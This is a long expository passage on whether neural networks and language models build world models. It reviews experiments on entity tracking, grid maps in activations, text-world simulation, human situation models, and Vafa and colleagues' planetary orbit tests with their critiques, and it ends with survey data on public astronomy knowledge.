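Vafa and colleagues' impossible streets are therefore weaker evidence against a world model than they seem, because a map drawn from a person's judgments could also contain impossible angles. The more important difference is in how people and the networks handle detours. A driver who finds a familiar street closed can usually turn at the next corner, keep the rough direction of the destination in mind and rejoin a street she knows. She doesn't need accurate angles for this, but she does need to recognize a corner as the same place whichever way she reached it, which the networks trained on shortest routes often failed to do.

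The driver has an advantage, though, because she can see the street signs. The networks had to work out their position from the whole list of turns, like a person giving directions with their eyes closed. Many people would lose track after 40 blocks, but those people could start again once told where they were. The shortest-route network might also recover if someone entered its current junction as a new starting point, since it was very good at planning ordinary trips from the beginning.

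## Situations described in a prompt

Llama-2's training text mentioned Dallas and Austin many times, but a prompt can describe a situation that no training text contains, such as the contents of three particular boxes. A model that represents this situation has to build the representation from the prompt alone, because its weights don't change while it processes the prompt.

### Beakers and boxes

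The early evidence comes from models that are now mainly of historical interest. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) examined how BART and T5 handle unstated consequences. For example, if a chest contains only a key and the next sentence is "You pick up the key", the chest is now empty.

"Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models" (2021) tested two models, BART and T5, after further training on transcripts of a text adventure and on instructions for draining, pouring and mixing beakers of coloured liquid. Linear probes then predicted each object's state from the models' activations. For T5, the probe got a beaker's final contents right 75.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed. It got all the beakers right at once in only 14.3% of cases.

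Li, Nye and Andreas also edited T5's record of the beakers. In a text where someone empties the first beaker, they replaced the activations for the second beaker with those from a text where someone empties the second. The share of T5's continuations that were consistent with both beakers being empty rose from 38% to 75%. T5 therefore used its record, though the record was often wrong.

Many later tests use boxes, following a design that Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced in 2023. The prompt lists what each box contains, gives some instructions for moving things, and asks what is where. Here is a small example, with the state that a model would need to track:

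| Text | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 contains the key, Box 2 contains the apple, and Box 3 is empty. | key | apple | nothing |
| Move the key from Box 1 to Box 3. | nothing | apple | key |
| Move the contents of Box 3 to Box 2. | nothing | apple, key | nothing |
| Put a coin in Box 1. | coin | apple, key | nothing |

The prompt then ends with "The key is in Box", and the right answer is 2. A model that relies on word association might answer 1, because the prompt contains the words "Box 1 contains the key", or 3, because that is the last box in any sentence about the key. Picking the last box named anywhere in the prompt also gives 1. To answer correctly, a model has to infer that "the contents of Box 3" included the key.

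A model could do this by waiting for the question and then tracing the key forward through the moves, instead of updating a table after every sentence. Both methods give the right answer, so researchers would have to look at the activations to tell them apart.

Models also trained on computer code did better at this task, according to *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024). This is plausible because programs also change the values of named things line by line. But *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) questions whether code helps with tracking in general or only with prompts that resemble programs. It tests models on natural stories, where they do far better than the box tests had suggested. Stories rarely involve moving objects between numbered boxes, so a poor score on the box task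 may partly reflect its unusual format.

### A grid that appears in the activations

Researchers can learn more about how a model represents a situation if the situation has a shape. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then moved repeatedly from one word to a neighbouring one, listing each word they visited. They gave Llama-3.1-8B only this list, without mentioning the grid.

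For each word, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the last 50 words of the list. They then plotted these averages along the two directions of greatest variation. Once the list was long enough, the plot looked like the grid. In a similar test with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in the sixth layer, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. By about the 26th layer, they were nearly opposite each other, as they were on the ring.

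Park and colleagues measured the match with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A low E means neighbouring words have similar activations. E reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting a valid next word.

The model might just have been copying, repeating whatever had followed a word when it appeared earlier. On a grid of n words, the chance that a given word has appeared within the first l words is roughly 1 − ((n−1)/n)ˡ, which is 87% for a 25-word grid after 50 steps. Llama's accuracy didn't follow this curve. It rose slowly at first and then much faster, and the speed-up came later on bigger grids. This counts against the simplest kind of copying, but a more gradual kind could still be part of the explanation.

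The plots are also less informative than they look. Park and colleagues prove that if neighbours' activations are as similar as possible without all the words becoming identical, a plot like theirs must show the grid. So the plots mostly show that neighbours have become alike. A network might make them alike just by mixing each word's activations with those of the words next to it in the list, whether or not later layers use the result. In a preliminary experiment, changing the activations along the plotted directions affected the model's ability to name a valid next word, which suggests that the model makes some use of the layout.

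Park and colleagues also put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The usual order, learned in training, remained in the two main directions of the activations, and the scrambled order appeared in the next two. With enough text in the prompt, the model still followed the scrambled order.

### Using the grid for something else

In Park and colleagues' test, the model only had to continue the walk. Lepori and colleagues tested whether four models, OLMo 2 and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, could use the same grid for anything else.

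Their first change was a very small one to where the walk appeared. When it was at the beginning of the models' own answer, the models reliably continued it with a valid word. They struggled when it was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens between it and the answer, even though the models' activations reflected the grid at least as well.

In the second test, the models had to infer a new rule from examples. After the walk, the prompt gave pairs of words in which the second word was two squares below the first, followed by a new word whose partner the models had to name. They couldn't copy the answer from a neighbouring position in the walk, because each step covered only one square.

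The models got about 40% right on the four-by-four grid. Guessing among all 16 words would be right about 6% of the time, but the examples in the prompt made it possible to narrow the choice. Only eight words on this grid have another word two squares below them, and the prompt used six of these pairs as examples. Ruling out those 12 words and the word in the question leaves three. Guessing among those three would be right a third of the time, and 40% is only slightly better.

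Some of the models scored above 75% when Lepori and colleagues gave the coordinates of every word in the prompt, so the rule wasn't their main difficulty. In the original version, the words' activations reflected the grid less well in the example pairs than in the walk, which suggests that the models had not carried the layout over to the new task.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which could reason at length before answering, did better when the words were arranged in a line. On grids, their accuracy collapsed even after walks of 1,500 words. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly if the prompt gave the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, so a model can recognize a grid without being able to navigate it. The marking of these descriptions didn't check whether the models could place each word correctly.

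### Worked examples from other grids

Matsutani and colleagues reported in September 2026 that models do much better at this kind of task if the prompt first shows how to do it. Their grids held the names of fruits, and each walk was 48 to 80 words long. Before the question, the researchers added up to 32 worked examples, each with its own walk, pairs and answer. The example grids had the same shape as the question's grid but had the fruits in different places, so they didn't show where any fruit was in the question's grid.

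Accuracy improved in nine models from seven families. With 32 examples, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right, although the researchers had turned off its step-by-step reasoning. The examples couldn't reveal where any fruit was, so they must have helped in some other way. They can't have helped only by revealing the shape of the grid, because examples from grids of other shapes also helped the Qwen3 models.

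The worked examples don't seem to have given the models a better map. Matsutani and colleagues trained a probe to tell pairs of neighbouring fruits from other pairs. In a middle layer of the smallest Qwen3 model they tested, the probe scored 0.78 without examples and 0.76 with 16, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the part of the activations that held the map had shifted, and a probe trained on prompts without examples was less accurate on prompts with them. The researchers think the map moved to where later computation could use it.

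They tested this by erasing the map, and separately by erasing a random part of the activations of the same size. In the same Qwen3 model on the four-by-four grid, their figures work out to the following typical drops in the probability of the right answer:

| | Map erased | Random part erased |
|---|---|---|
| No worked examples | 11% | 20% |
| 16 worked examples | 10% | 5% |

With examples, erasing the map did about twice as much damage as erasing something random, but without them it did less damage than random erasure. Adding examples increased the damage from erasing the map, relative to random erasure, in all 15 combinations of model and layout, and 12 of the increases were statistically significant. But the damage from erasing the map itself grew in only eight combinations. The damage from random erasure shrank in all 15, which accounts for much of the change. The experiment therefore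 supports only the claim that, with examples, the models use the map more relative to the rest of their activations. It is also less specific than the Othello edits, because erasing a map doesn't show that moving one fruit would change the answer to match.

The shortcut is a bigger problem, because worked examples can teach a model that the answer is always a fruit that hasn't yet appeared in a pair. To check for this, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk in the question, which destroys most of the information about which fruits are neighbours. The Qwen3 models did nearly as well as before, so most of their improvement must have come from ruling out fruits that had already appeared in pairs. GPT-6.1-Terra and two other commercial models did clearly worse with the shuffled walk. They also picked the right fruit from the last three much more often than a third of the time.

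So the strongest models can build a map of a new grid from a prompt and use it for a task other than continuing the walk, at least after some practice problems. The evidence that smaller models can do this is much weaker, even though the activations in which researchers found the map came from those models.

### Predicting the next state of a text world

Unlike a grid of fruits, most situations change. *From Word to World*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), tested whether language models can simulate a changing environment. One of its environments is ALFWorld, a household game played in text. The simulator's prompt lists what is in every cupboard, including the closed ones. Another model, the agent, then gives commands, such as to open a cupboard or pick up a mug, and the simulator has to predict the game's reply.

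A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real reply exactly, including whether the task was complete.

| Replies predicted exactly | Household | Science laboratory | Text adventure | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35% | 13% | 9% | 46% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67% | 49% | 44% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 65% | 57% | 18% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77% | 73% | 49% | 57% |
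| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the environment | 99.9% | 98.6% | 71% | 79% |

The first four rows probably understate what the models could predict. GPT-5 is unlikely to have learned how a laboratory works from three examples, but it could have learned the wording of the game's replies. Without examples, GPT-5 did worse in the laboratory than the older and much smaller GPT-4o mini, which scored 41%. The models are also from 2025, and current ones are probably better.

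The last row shows what a small model can do after training on tens of thousands of runs. Li and colleagues collected runs of up to 50 turns, long enough for even a low error rate to matter a lot. If errors were independent, a simulator that is right 98.6% of the time would get 50 replies in a row right in about half of all runs, while one that is right 77% of the time would almost never do so.

But a simulator can be wrong about a fork in a drawer and still be good enough for an agent that needs a mug. Li and colleagues therefore let agents attempt whole tasks in the simulated world, then replayed the same commands in the real one. They divided the success rate of the replayed commands by the agents' usual success rate in the real environment, so a score near 1 means that plans made in the simulation worked about as well as plans made in reality. The trained Qwen model averaged 0.96 in the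 household, 0.91 in the laboratory, 0.92 in the text adventure and 0.67 in the shop.

The shop was hardest because the simulator had to invent search results without information about what the real shop stocked. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, the score for the agent GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Most of that failure therefore came from missing information rather than from losing track of the situation.

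Accuracy also fell when agents behaved unusually. The training runs all came from GPT-4o, and weaker agents made moves that GPT-4o rarely made. In a smaller experiment in the laboratory, GPT-4o mini scored 0.49 in a simulator trained only on GPT-4o's runs and 0.81 in one trained on runs by four different agents. The Manhattan networks likewise handled detours better after training on random walks.

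These are tests of behaviour, so they are evidence of an implicit world model. The household results are hard to explain by memorized rooms, because the simulators also did well with new layouts and new types of room. The simulators could still depend on many narrow rules about cupboards and mugs.

### What readers remember and what they miss

Psychologists call a reader's mental model of what a text describes a situation model. In 1972, John Bransford, Richard Barclay and Jeffery Franks found that listeners remembered the scene a sentence described better than its words. Some people heard sentences such as "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them." Afterwards, they often couldn't tell whether they had heard that the fish swam beneath "them" or beneath "it", meaning the log. Both versions describe the same scene, because the turtles are on the log. Other people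 heard that the turtles were beside the log, so the two versions described different scenes, and these listeners confused the versions much less.

Readers also update the scene. In a 1987 study by Arthur Glenberg, Marion Meyer and Karen Lindem, people read stories such as one in which a man either puts on a sweatshirt or takes it off before jogging. A few lines later, readers recognized the word "sweatshirt" faster if he was still wearing it. Both versions mention the sweatshirt equally often, so word association alone doesn't explain the difference.

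A language model needs a situation model less than a person does, because the exact words of the prompt remain available to it. People forget the wording within seconds and have to rely on what they understood. A language model can go back to the sentence about the turtles, and it can trace the key through the boxes when someone asks. This may be one reason why models build maps that they don't use.

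People's situation models have gaps too. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* reports that human tracking of the things in natural stories was "far from perfect", and that models with fewer than a billion weights did better. The higher scores don't show that the models track things the way people do, since the models could have got many answers from the wording.

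The best-known failure of this kind is the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer two, even if they know that Noah built the ark. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described the effect in 1981. It depends on the two names having something in common, so hardly anyone accepts Nixon in place of Noah. In 2008, Hyunjin Song and Norbert Schwarz found that 88% of people missed the error when the question was in a readable font, compared with 53% when the font was hard to read.

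This is much firmer evidence than Alexander had for his claim about inattentive adults. The people in these experiments had the right fact in memory and didn't use it, which is close to what Lepori and colleagues mean by an inert representation. The difficult font contained no information about Noah, but it made people more likely to notice the mistake, presumably because they read more carefully. Matsutani and colleagues' examples likewise didn't show where the fruits were in the question's grid, but the strongest models used that grid better when the prompt included the examples.

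The two failures differ in how easily they can be corrected. Someone who doesn't notice that the question says Moses instead of Noah will usually give the right name if asked who built the ark. The smaller models had the grid in their activations, but they still relied mostly on elimination even with up to 32 worked examples. The Moses illusion is a good reason not to infer from one wrong answer that a model lacks the relevant information, but a much weaker one when the model keeps failing after plenty of help.

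## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without Newton's law

In the cases so far, a system needed to know the state of something, such as a board or a set of boxes. Planetary orbits also test whether it knows the law by which the state changes. Astronomers predicted the planets' positions accurately long before anyone knew the law of gravitation, so accurate prediction doesn't require knowing the law. Drawing on this history, Vafa and colleagues tested in 2025 whether a network that predicts orbits has also discovered gravity.

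### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found three rules that describe how the planets move. Each planet follows an ellipse, with the Sun at one of the two points, called foci, that define the ellipse's shape. A planet moves faster when it is closer to the Sun, so that the line between them sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The square of the time T that a planet takes to orbit the Sun is proportional to the cube of its average distance a from it, or T² ∝ a³, so a planet four times as far out takes eight times as long.

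Isaac Newton published the reason in 1687. Any two bodies attract each other with a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. Together with Newton's laws of motion, this formula produces Kepler's ellipses, and it also applies to cannonballs, tides and satellites. On the scale that Mitchell borrowed from Andreas, Kepler had an orrery and Newton had a simulator, since Kepler's rules don't include the Sun's mass and can't show what would happen if it changed.

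Kepler's description is still a world model. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* compares it with a system that draws smooth curves through the recorded positions of Mars in the sky. Kepler's model calculates where the Earth and Mars are in space and uses this to predict where Mars will appear. So a network that predicts orbits well might be continuing curves, fitting ellipses or computing forces.

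### A network trained on ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star between half and five times as heavy as the Sun. They recorded positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the other half. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and gave every bin its own token, so that a transformer could learn orbits by next-token prediction. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens of this data.

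The model's predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in its training data. Its squared error a hundred steps ahead was still about a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets had not moved.

The simulation left out the pull of the planets on each other, which is tiny compared with the star's. Every orbit was therefore a perfect ellipse, and a network that had learned only Kepler's description could predict all of them. Real orbits deviate slightly from Kepler's ellipses, and in 1846 astronomers used Newton's law and the deviations in Uranus's orbit to find Neptune. The network's training data contained no such deviations, so going beyond Kepler would have done little to improve its predictions.

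### How the inductive bias probe works

To use the inductive bias probe, researchers teach a network a new task from a few examples and study how it generalizes. Despite its name, the probe doesn't read the network's activations. A few examples are always consistent with many rules, so every learner has to favour some rules over others. If a network has a certain world model, it should favour rules about the states in that model.

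The method is easiest to follow with the walker on a row of squares:

1. Give each square a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Take 100 strings of moves and label each with the label of the square where it ends.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples, which means training it further on the new task.
4. Record the copy's answers for new strings.
5. Repeat this 100 times with new labels, starting from the original network each time.

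Let m_D(x) be the answer for string x after fine-tuning on the set of examples D, and let φ(x) be the square where x ends. Vafa and colleagues then calculate two scores:

R-IB = P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′) given that φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′) given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

R-IB measures how often the network gives the same answer for two strings that end on the same square. D-IB measures how often it gives different answers for strings that end on different squares. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

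Orbits need a different version of the test because the state consists of continuous quantities, namely the relative positions and velocities of the bodies, and their masses. Instead of random labels, the researchers used random weighted sums of these quantities. They compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. If the network worked from the Newtonian state, it should give similar answers for two inputs whenever the oracle does.

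The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones. Vafa and colleagues then made the test easier by giving the network two known values from each orbit and asking only for the rest of that orbit, but it still did poorly.

### Five laws of gravity

They also fine-tuned the network on 1% of the force vectors for the planets of our own solar system and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were often wrong. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other solar systems. To look for the law behind these predictions, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through many formulas for a simple one that fits the data.

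Vafa and colleagues did this for five samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies:

| | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

In three of the five formulas, the force doesn't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law all five times when it was run on the oracle's predictions.

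Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. There is probably a simpler explanation. The five galaxies were drawn at random from the same pool of test systems, so they didn't differ systematically, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. The search always returns a formula, so if no simple formula fits the predictions well, it will return a different bad one each time.

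The oracle also had the advantage of receiving the planets' masses. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so a planet ten times heavier than another follows almost the same orbit around a star, even though the force on it is ten times as strong. The network couldn't infer this difference in force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data.

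Two other results suggest that missing masses don't explain the failure. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the strongest force on each planet had length one. This removes the masses from the problem, but the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies whose masses were more similar, so that both visibly move. The search returned m₁ × 1/exp(r), which weakens with distance but isn't Newton's law.

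### Walkers and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues also applied the inductive bias probe to the walker and to Othello. The networks scored well when the walker's row had two or three squares, but their scores fell as the row got longer. The transformer did consistently worse than the four other designs.

On both tasks, the networks tended to merge states with the same legal moves, such as the three middle squares in a row of five. In Othello, the transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. D-IB was lower for boards with the same legal moves in all five designs. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to write out the whole board, the resulting boards often contained errors but still had the right set of legal moves.

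MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) reports that Othello models do badly at inferring the arrangement of the pieces. That is too strong. Probes can read nearly every square from Othello-GPT, and Vafa and colleagues' own paper contains evidence that their transformer had learned a lot about the board. They fine-tuned it to answer three new questions about the board, and did the same with an identical network that began with random weights:

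| Transformer on Othello | Random starting weights | Trained first to predict moves |
|---|---|---|
| R-IB | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| D-IB | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does Black have more discs on the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Learning to predict moves cut the error rate on the first question from about 25% to 4%. Counting each side's discs requires the colour of every disc, including those that don't affect the next move. But the trained network's inductive bias scores in the first two rows are no better than the untrained network's, and one is clearly worse. If these scores measured how well a network represents the board, the untrained network would appear to represent it better than the one trained on 20 million games of Othello.

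The random labels may explain part of this disagreement. Someone who understood Othello would expect most facts about two boards to be the same if the boards differed by a single disc, and would guess that they have the same label. D-IB counts this guess as a failure to distinguish the boards. R-IB doesn't have this problem, because two move sequences that lead to the same board should always get the same answer. The trained transformer's R-IB of 0.70 is therefore better evidence of a real weakness than its D-IB.

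Vafa and colleagues write that networks with better inductive bias scores also answer the new questions better. As evidence, they report correlations between accuracy and a combined score, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), without their signs. Recalculated from the published scores of all ten networks (five designs, each with and without training), the correlations range from about −0.5 to −0.96, so networks with higher combined scores tended to do worse. These correlations don't support the claim. They aren't good evidence for the opposite claim either, because one untrained network with an extreme score causes much of the pattern.

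### An unlabelled column of numbers

The orbit network's training data included no physics books. Vafa and colleagues therefore also tested three language models whose training data did include them, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and gave an "outcome" for 10 of them, and the model had to fill in the other 440. The outcome was the strength of the gravitational force. The prompt didn't mention forces, but it described the model as a physics expert and stated that the planet was orbiting the Sun. They tested each model on five solar systems.

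Most of the predictions were poor. Symbolic regression gave simpler formulas than it had for the orbit network, though Vafa and colleagues note that this may be because they used fewer solar systems.

All three models can state Newton's law when asked, so the test can't show that they lack it. They failed to recognize that it applied, which resembles the Moses illusion. The task is also harder than it looks, because the outcome could have been almost anything that varies along an orbit, such as speed or temperature. Even a perfect inverse-square pattern wouldn't identify the outcome as force, since the intensity of sunlight follows the same pattern.

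A good physics student with a calculator would probably plot the ten known outcomes against the planet's distance from the Sun. In the paper's example solar system, the distance falls from about 27.0 to 25.6 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, so the force rises by only about 11%. The student could draw a nearly straight line through the ten points and read off good answers for the other 440 without thinking of Newton. To find the law, she would have to multiply each outcome by the square of the distance and notice that the result stays the same. Over such a small range of distances, other formulas would fit almost as well.

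So a bad answer in a system like this one would mostly reflect poor data analysis, and a good answer wouldn't prove that the model had used Newton's law. Nobody has reported giving the same prompt to students, many of whom would presumably have trouble writing out 450 numbers, with or without a world model. A fairer test would also include a version that calls the outcome a force. If a model then used the right formula, its failure on the original version would be a failure to recognize that the outcome was a force, rather than a lack of knowledge.

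In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha went further and disguised the whole problem. He simulated 30 years of observations of a sun and a Mars-like planet, seen from an Earth-like one, and told ChatGPT Pro that the data came from a "nanocircuit" experiment with a simple, almost geometrical explanation. The model first described the data with circles around the observer, much as Ptolemy had. It later tried adding two circular motions together, which amounts to putting the Sun at the centre. It never reached ellipses, and after 67 minutes it gave a vague description of a rotating ray and a "breathing" orbit.

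This was a single attempt, and Panchekha admits that he may have made it too hard by hiding that the measurements were angles on a sphere. Kepler knew that he was looking at planets and had read Copernicus. Hiding the context stops a model from reciting the answer, but it also removes information that Kepler had.

### Smooth coordinates and a short memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues attributed the orbit network's failure to the tokens in *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026). The network starts with an unrelated random list of numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours, even though a person can easily see that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501.

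Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa's team had released. A linear probe could recover each bin's coordinate from the network's list of numbers for that bin with an R² of only about 0.86. In the network's version of space, a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds of points. Newton's formula requires the distance between two bodies, which is hard to calculate from such inaccurate coordinates.

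Liu and colleagues then trained small transformers on a simpler problem, single planets orbiting a fixed star, and made three changes. The first was to give the networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby points had similar inputs. But this let errors build up when a network predicted many steps ahead, using its own predictions as inputs, until the predicted planets fell into the star or flew away. The second change was therefore to add random errors to the past positions during training, which taught the networks to recover from mistakes. With these two changes, the networks predicted orbits more accurately than the best versions that used tokens.

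The third change was to shorten the networks' memory. Newton's laws determine a planet's next position from its current position and velocity, and two recent positions are enough to estimate both. Liu and colleagues varied how many past positions a network could see, then used linear probes to look for the force and for the size and shape of the ellipse:

| Fit of the probe (R²) | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
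|---|---|---|
| Newtonian quantities (the force) | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Keplerian quantities (the ellipse) | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Networks with a long memory apparently fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue it, while those with a short memory apparently compute the force. The change from one method to the other was gradual. The long-memory networks also predicted better, because a fit to 100 points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. A researcher who picked the most accurate network would therefore get one that fits ellipses, as Kepler did, instead of one that computes the force.

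The 0.999 is less impressive than it sounds. For short time steps, a planet's next position is approximately

x(next) ≈ 2x(now) − x(before) + A(Δt)²

where A is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, and Δt is the time step. Rearranging gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions. A linear probe computes exactly this kind of sum, so it should find the direction and approximate size of the acceleration along each axis in almost any network that holds two positions and predicts the third well. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed their criteria partly to exclude cases like this, in which the task forces the network to represent the quantity. The probe also recovered the overall strength of the force, which isn't a weighted sum of positions, so the formula doesn't explain everything.

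The repair may also not work on the original data. Every star in Liu and colleagues' simulation had the same mass, but the stars in Vafa and colleagues' simulation differed in mass by up to a factor of ten. A network can estimate how fast a planet is moving from two positions, but it would need at least a third to estimate how strongly the star is pulling the planet.

### Whether fine-tuning destroyed the physics

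Another reply from the same month, *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size. It argues that the transformer had learned a good deal about force, but that the test's fine-tuning destroyed this knowledge before anyone could measure it.

The researchers tested the network on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of its training data. A linear probe on the original network, with its weights frozen, predicted the force with a correlation of 0.91. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network must have computed some of the information the first probe used. After full fine-tuning, the correlation between the network's answers and the true force was only 0.05. When the researchers retrained just the last layer, it was 0.65.

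Internò and colleagues trace the damage to the later layers, where activations tracked speed and distance less well after fine-tuning. They point out that every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, so training on it did little to preserve what the network had learned about more varied systems.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, the team's best network predicted badly, and the linear probe's estimates of energy were off by 140% on average. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, presumably because the network learned the answer from the fine-tuning examples.

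This is a serious problem for the inductive bias probe. The correlation of 0.91 shows that the network had information about force, but there is no sign that it had the whole of Newton's law. When Internò and colleagues applied symbolic regression to their probe's output, they got 1/r² plus a leftover term that depended on the distance and the star's mass. Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the masses, but in their formula the star's mass appears only in the leftover term, which they describe as noise.

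A network may not use the information a probe can read from its activations. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict the motion of a pendulum. A linear probe could read the pendulum's energy from the network's activations perfectly, but replacing that value with the energy of a different swing had almost no effect on the predicted motion. The replacement also had almost no effect with a simulated orbit, where the probe's R² for energy was 0.80.

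In another experiment, Liao and Cao compared twelve networks from which a probe could read the relevant quantity equally well. Six of them failed outside their training conditions. Whether editing the quantity changed a network's output predicted which ones failed, while the probe's results did not.

A network can work out a planet's next position from its current position and velocity without using its energy. The force is more useful for this calculation. To show that a network uses the force, researchers would have to edit the network's internal representation of it and check whether the planet's predicted path changes in line with Newton's law. Researchers have made this kind of edit with discs in Othello, but neither Liu and colleagues nor Internò and colleagues did so with the force.

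### "Cannot" and "did not"

Vafa doesn't claim that the five absurd formulas prove next-token prediction can't discover physical laws. He told MIT that his team was asking only whether AI models have gotten from predictions to world models "so far", not whether they are capable of it.

*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* sets a useful standard for denying that a system has a robust world model. Researchers should either examine the system's internals or explain why their behavioural test would reveal everything the system can do. The inductive bias probe doesn't meet the second condition if fine-tuning damages the network, and the Othello results suggest that the probe can miss useful knowledge even when fine-tuning does no damage.

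Changes to the set-up have also produced much better results. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) describes networks that compute a separate vector for each pair of bodies, which can naturally be interpreted as a force. Symbolic regression can turn these vectors into a readable law. In 2023, Pablo Lemos and colleagues used this method to recover Newton's law of gravitation from the real motions of the solar system, although they had built Newton's laws of motion into the network. Liu and colleagues built in much less, but they chose the short memory because they knew what kind of law they were looking for.

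The orbit experiments are good evidence that a model can predict accurately without learning a general law, but poor evidence that transformers can't learn one. Nobody has yet shown that an ordinary transformer trained only to predict orbits can apply gravity to a new problem. Learning to do so may be difficult when every orbit in the training data is a perfect ellipse.

A network can also have a world model without finding Newton's law. Kepler looked for a physical cause of the planets' motion and didn't find the right one, yet he had a model of the solar system. The long-memory networks seem to have something similar, since probes can read the size and shape of the ellipse from them almost perfectly. Nobody has reported the same test on Vafa and colleagues' original network, so it might contain Kepler's ellipses or only many curve-fitting tricks.

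## What the public knows about astronomy

Kepler had a model of the solar system without knowing the law of gravitation, but many adults today seem to know much less than he did. About a quarter of Americans don't say that the Earth goes around the Sun when asked, and this figure has barely changed in 30 years. Defenders of language models have cited it, noting that nobody concludes that these people have no world model. But some people guess, and a short answer reveals little about how someone pictures the solar system.

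### Thirty years of one question

Since 1988, interviewers have asked samples of American adults whether the Earth goes around the Sun or the Sun goes around the Earth. In each of the 15 rounds of the survey, between 71% and 76% gave the right answer, according to the National Science Board's *Correct answers to individual factual knowledge questions* (2020). The board oversees the US National Science Foundation, which ran the survey until 2001. Since 2006 the question has been part of the General Social Survey, a large, regular survey of American adults.

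In 2018, 72% of 1,175 people answered correctly. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so most of the change between surveys could be due to chance.

People who answered correctly then had to say whether the trip takes one day, one month or one year. In 2018, 54% of the whole sample got both questions right, up from 45% in 1988. The National Science Board's *Correct answers to individual factual knowledge questions, by respondent characteristic* (2020) gives the results by education. The last column here follows from the two before it:

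| Education, 2018 | Earth goes around the Sun | Also knew it takes a year | Share of those right on the first question who knew the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 56% | 31% | 55% |
| High school diploma | 67% | 46% | 69% |
| Some college | 73% | 58% | 79% |
| Bachelor's degree | 81% | 68% | 84% |
| Graduate or professional degree | 88% | 69% | 78% |

Nearly a third of people with a graduate degree missed at least one of the two questions. The sample included only 114 people with graduate degrees, so the small differences between the last two rows mean little. Among people who did well on a ten-word vocabulary test, 85% were right about the Earth and the Sun, compared with 60% of those with the lowest scores. Some people may have misunderstood the wording, but people with more schooling also tend to have larger vocabularies.

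The General Social Survey's *earthsun* page, which documents the question, lists no survey round after 2018, so this series has no newer figure. Interviewers asked Americans about their attitudes to science again in 2022, as reported in *Public Perceptions of Science and Technology* by NCSES, the National Science Foundation's statistics office. But researchers have become less interested in testing facts. According to NCSES's *Public Familiarity with Science and Technology Research Processes*, recent work concentrates on whether people understand how scientists do research.

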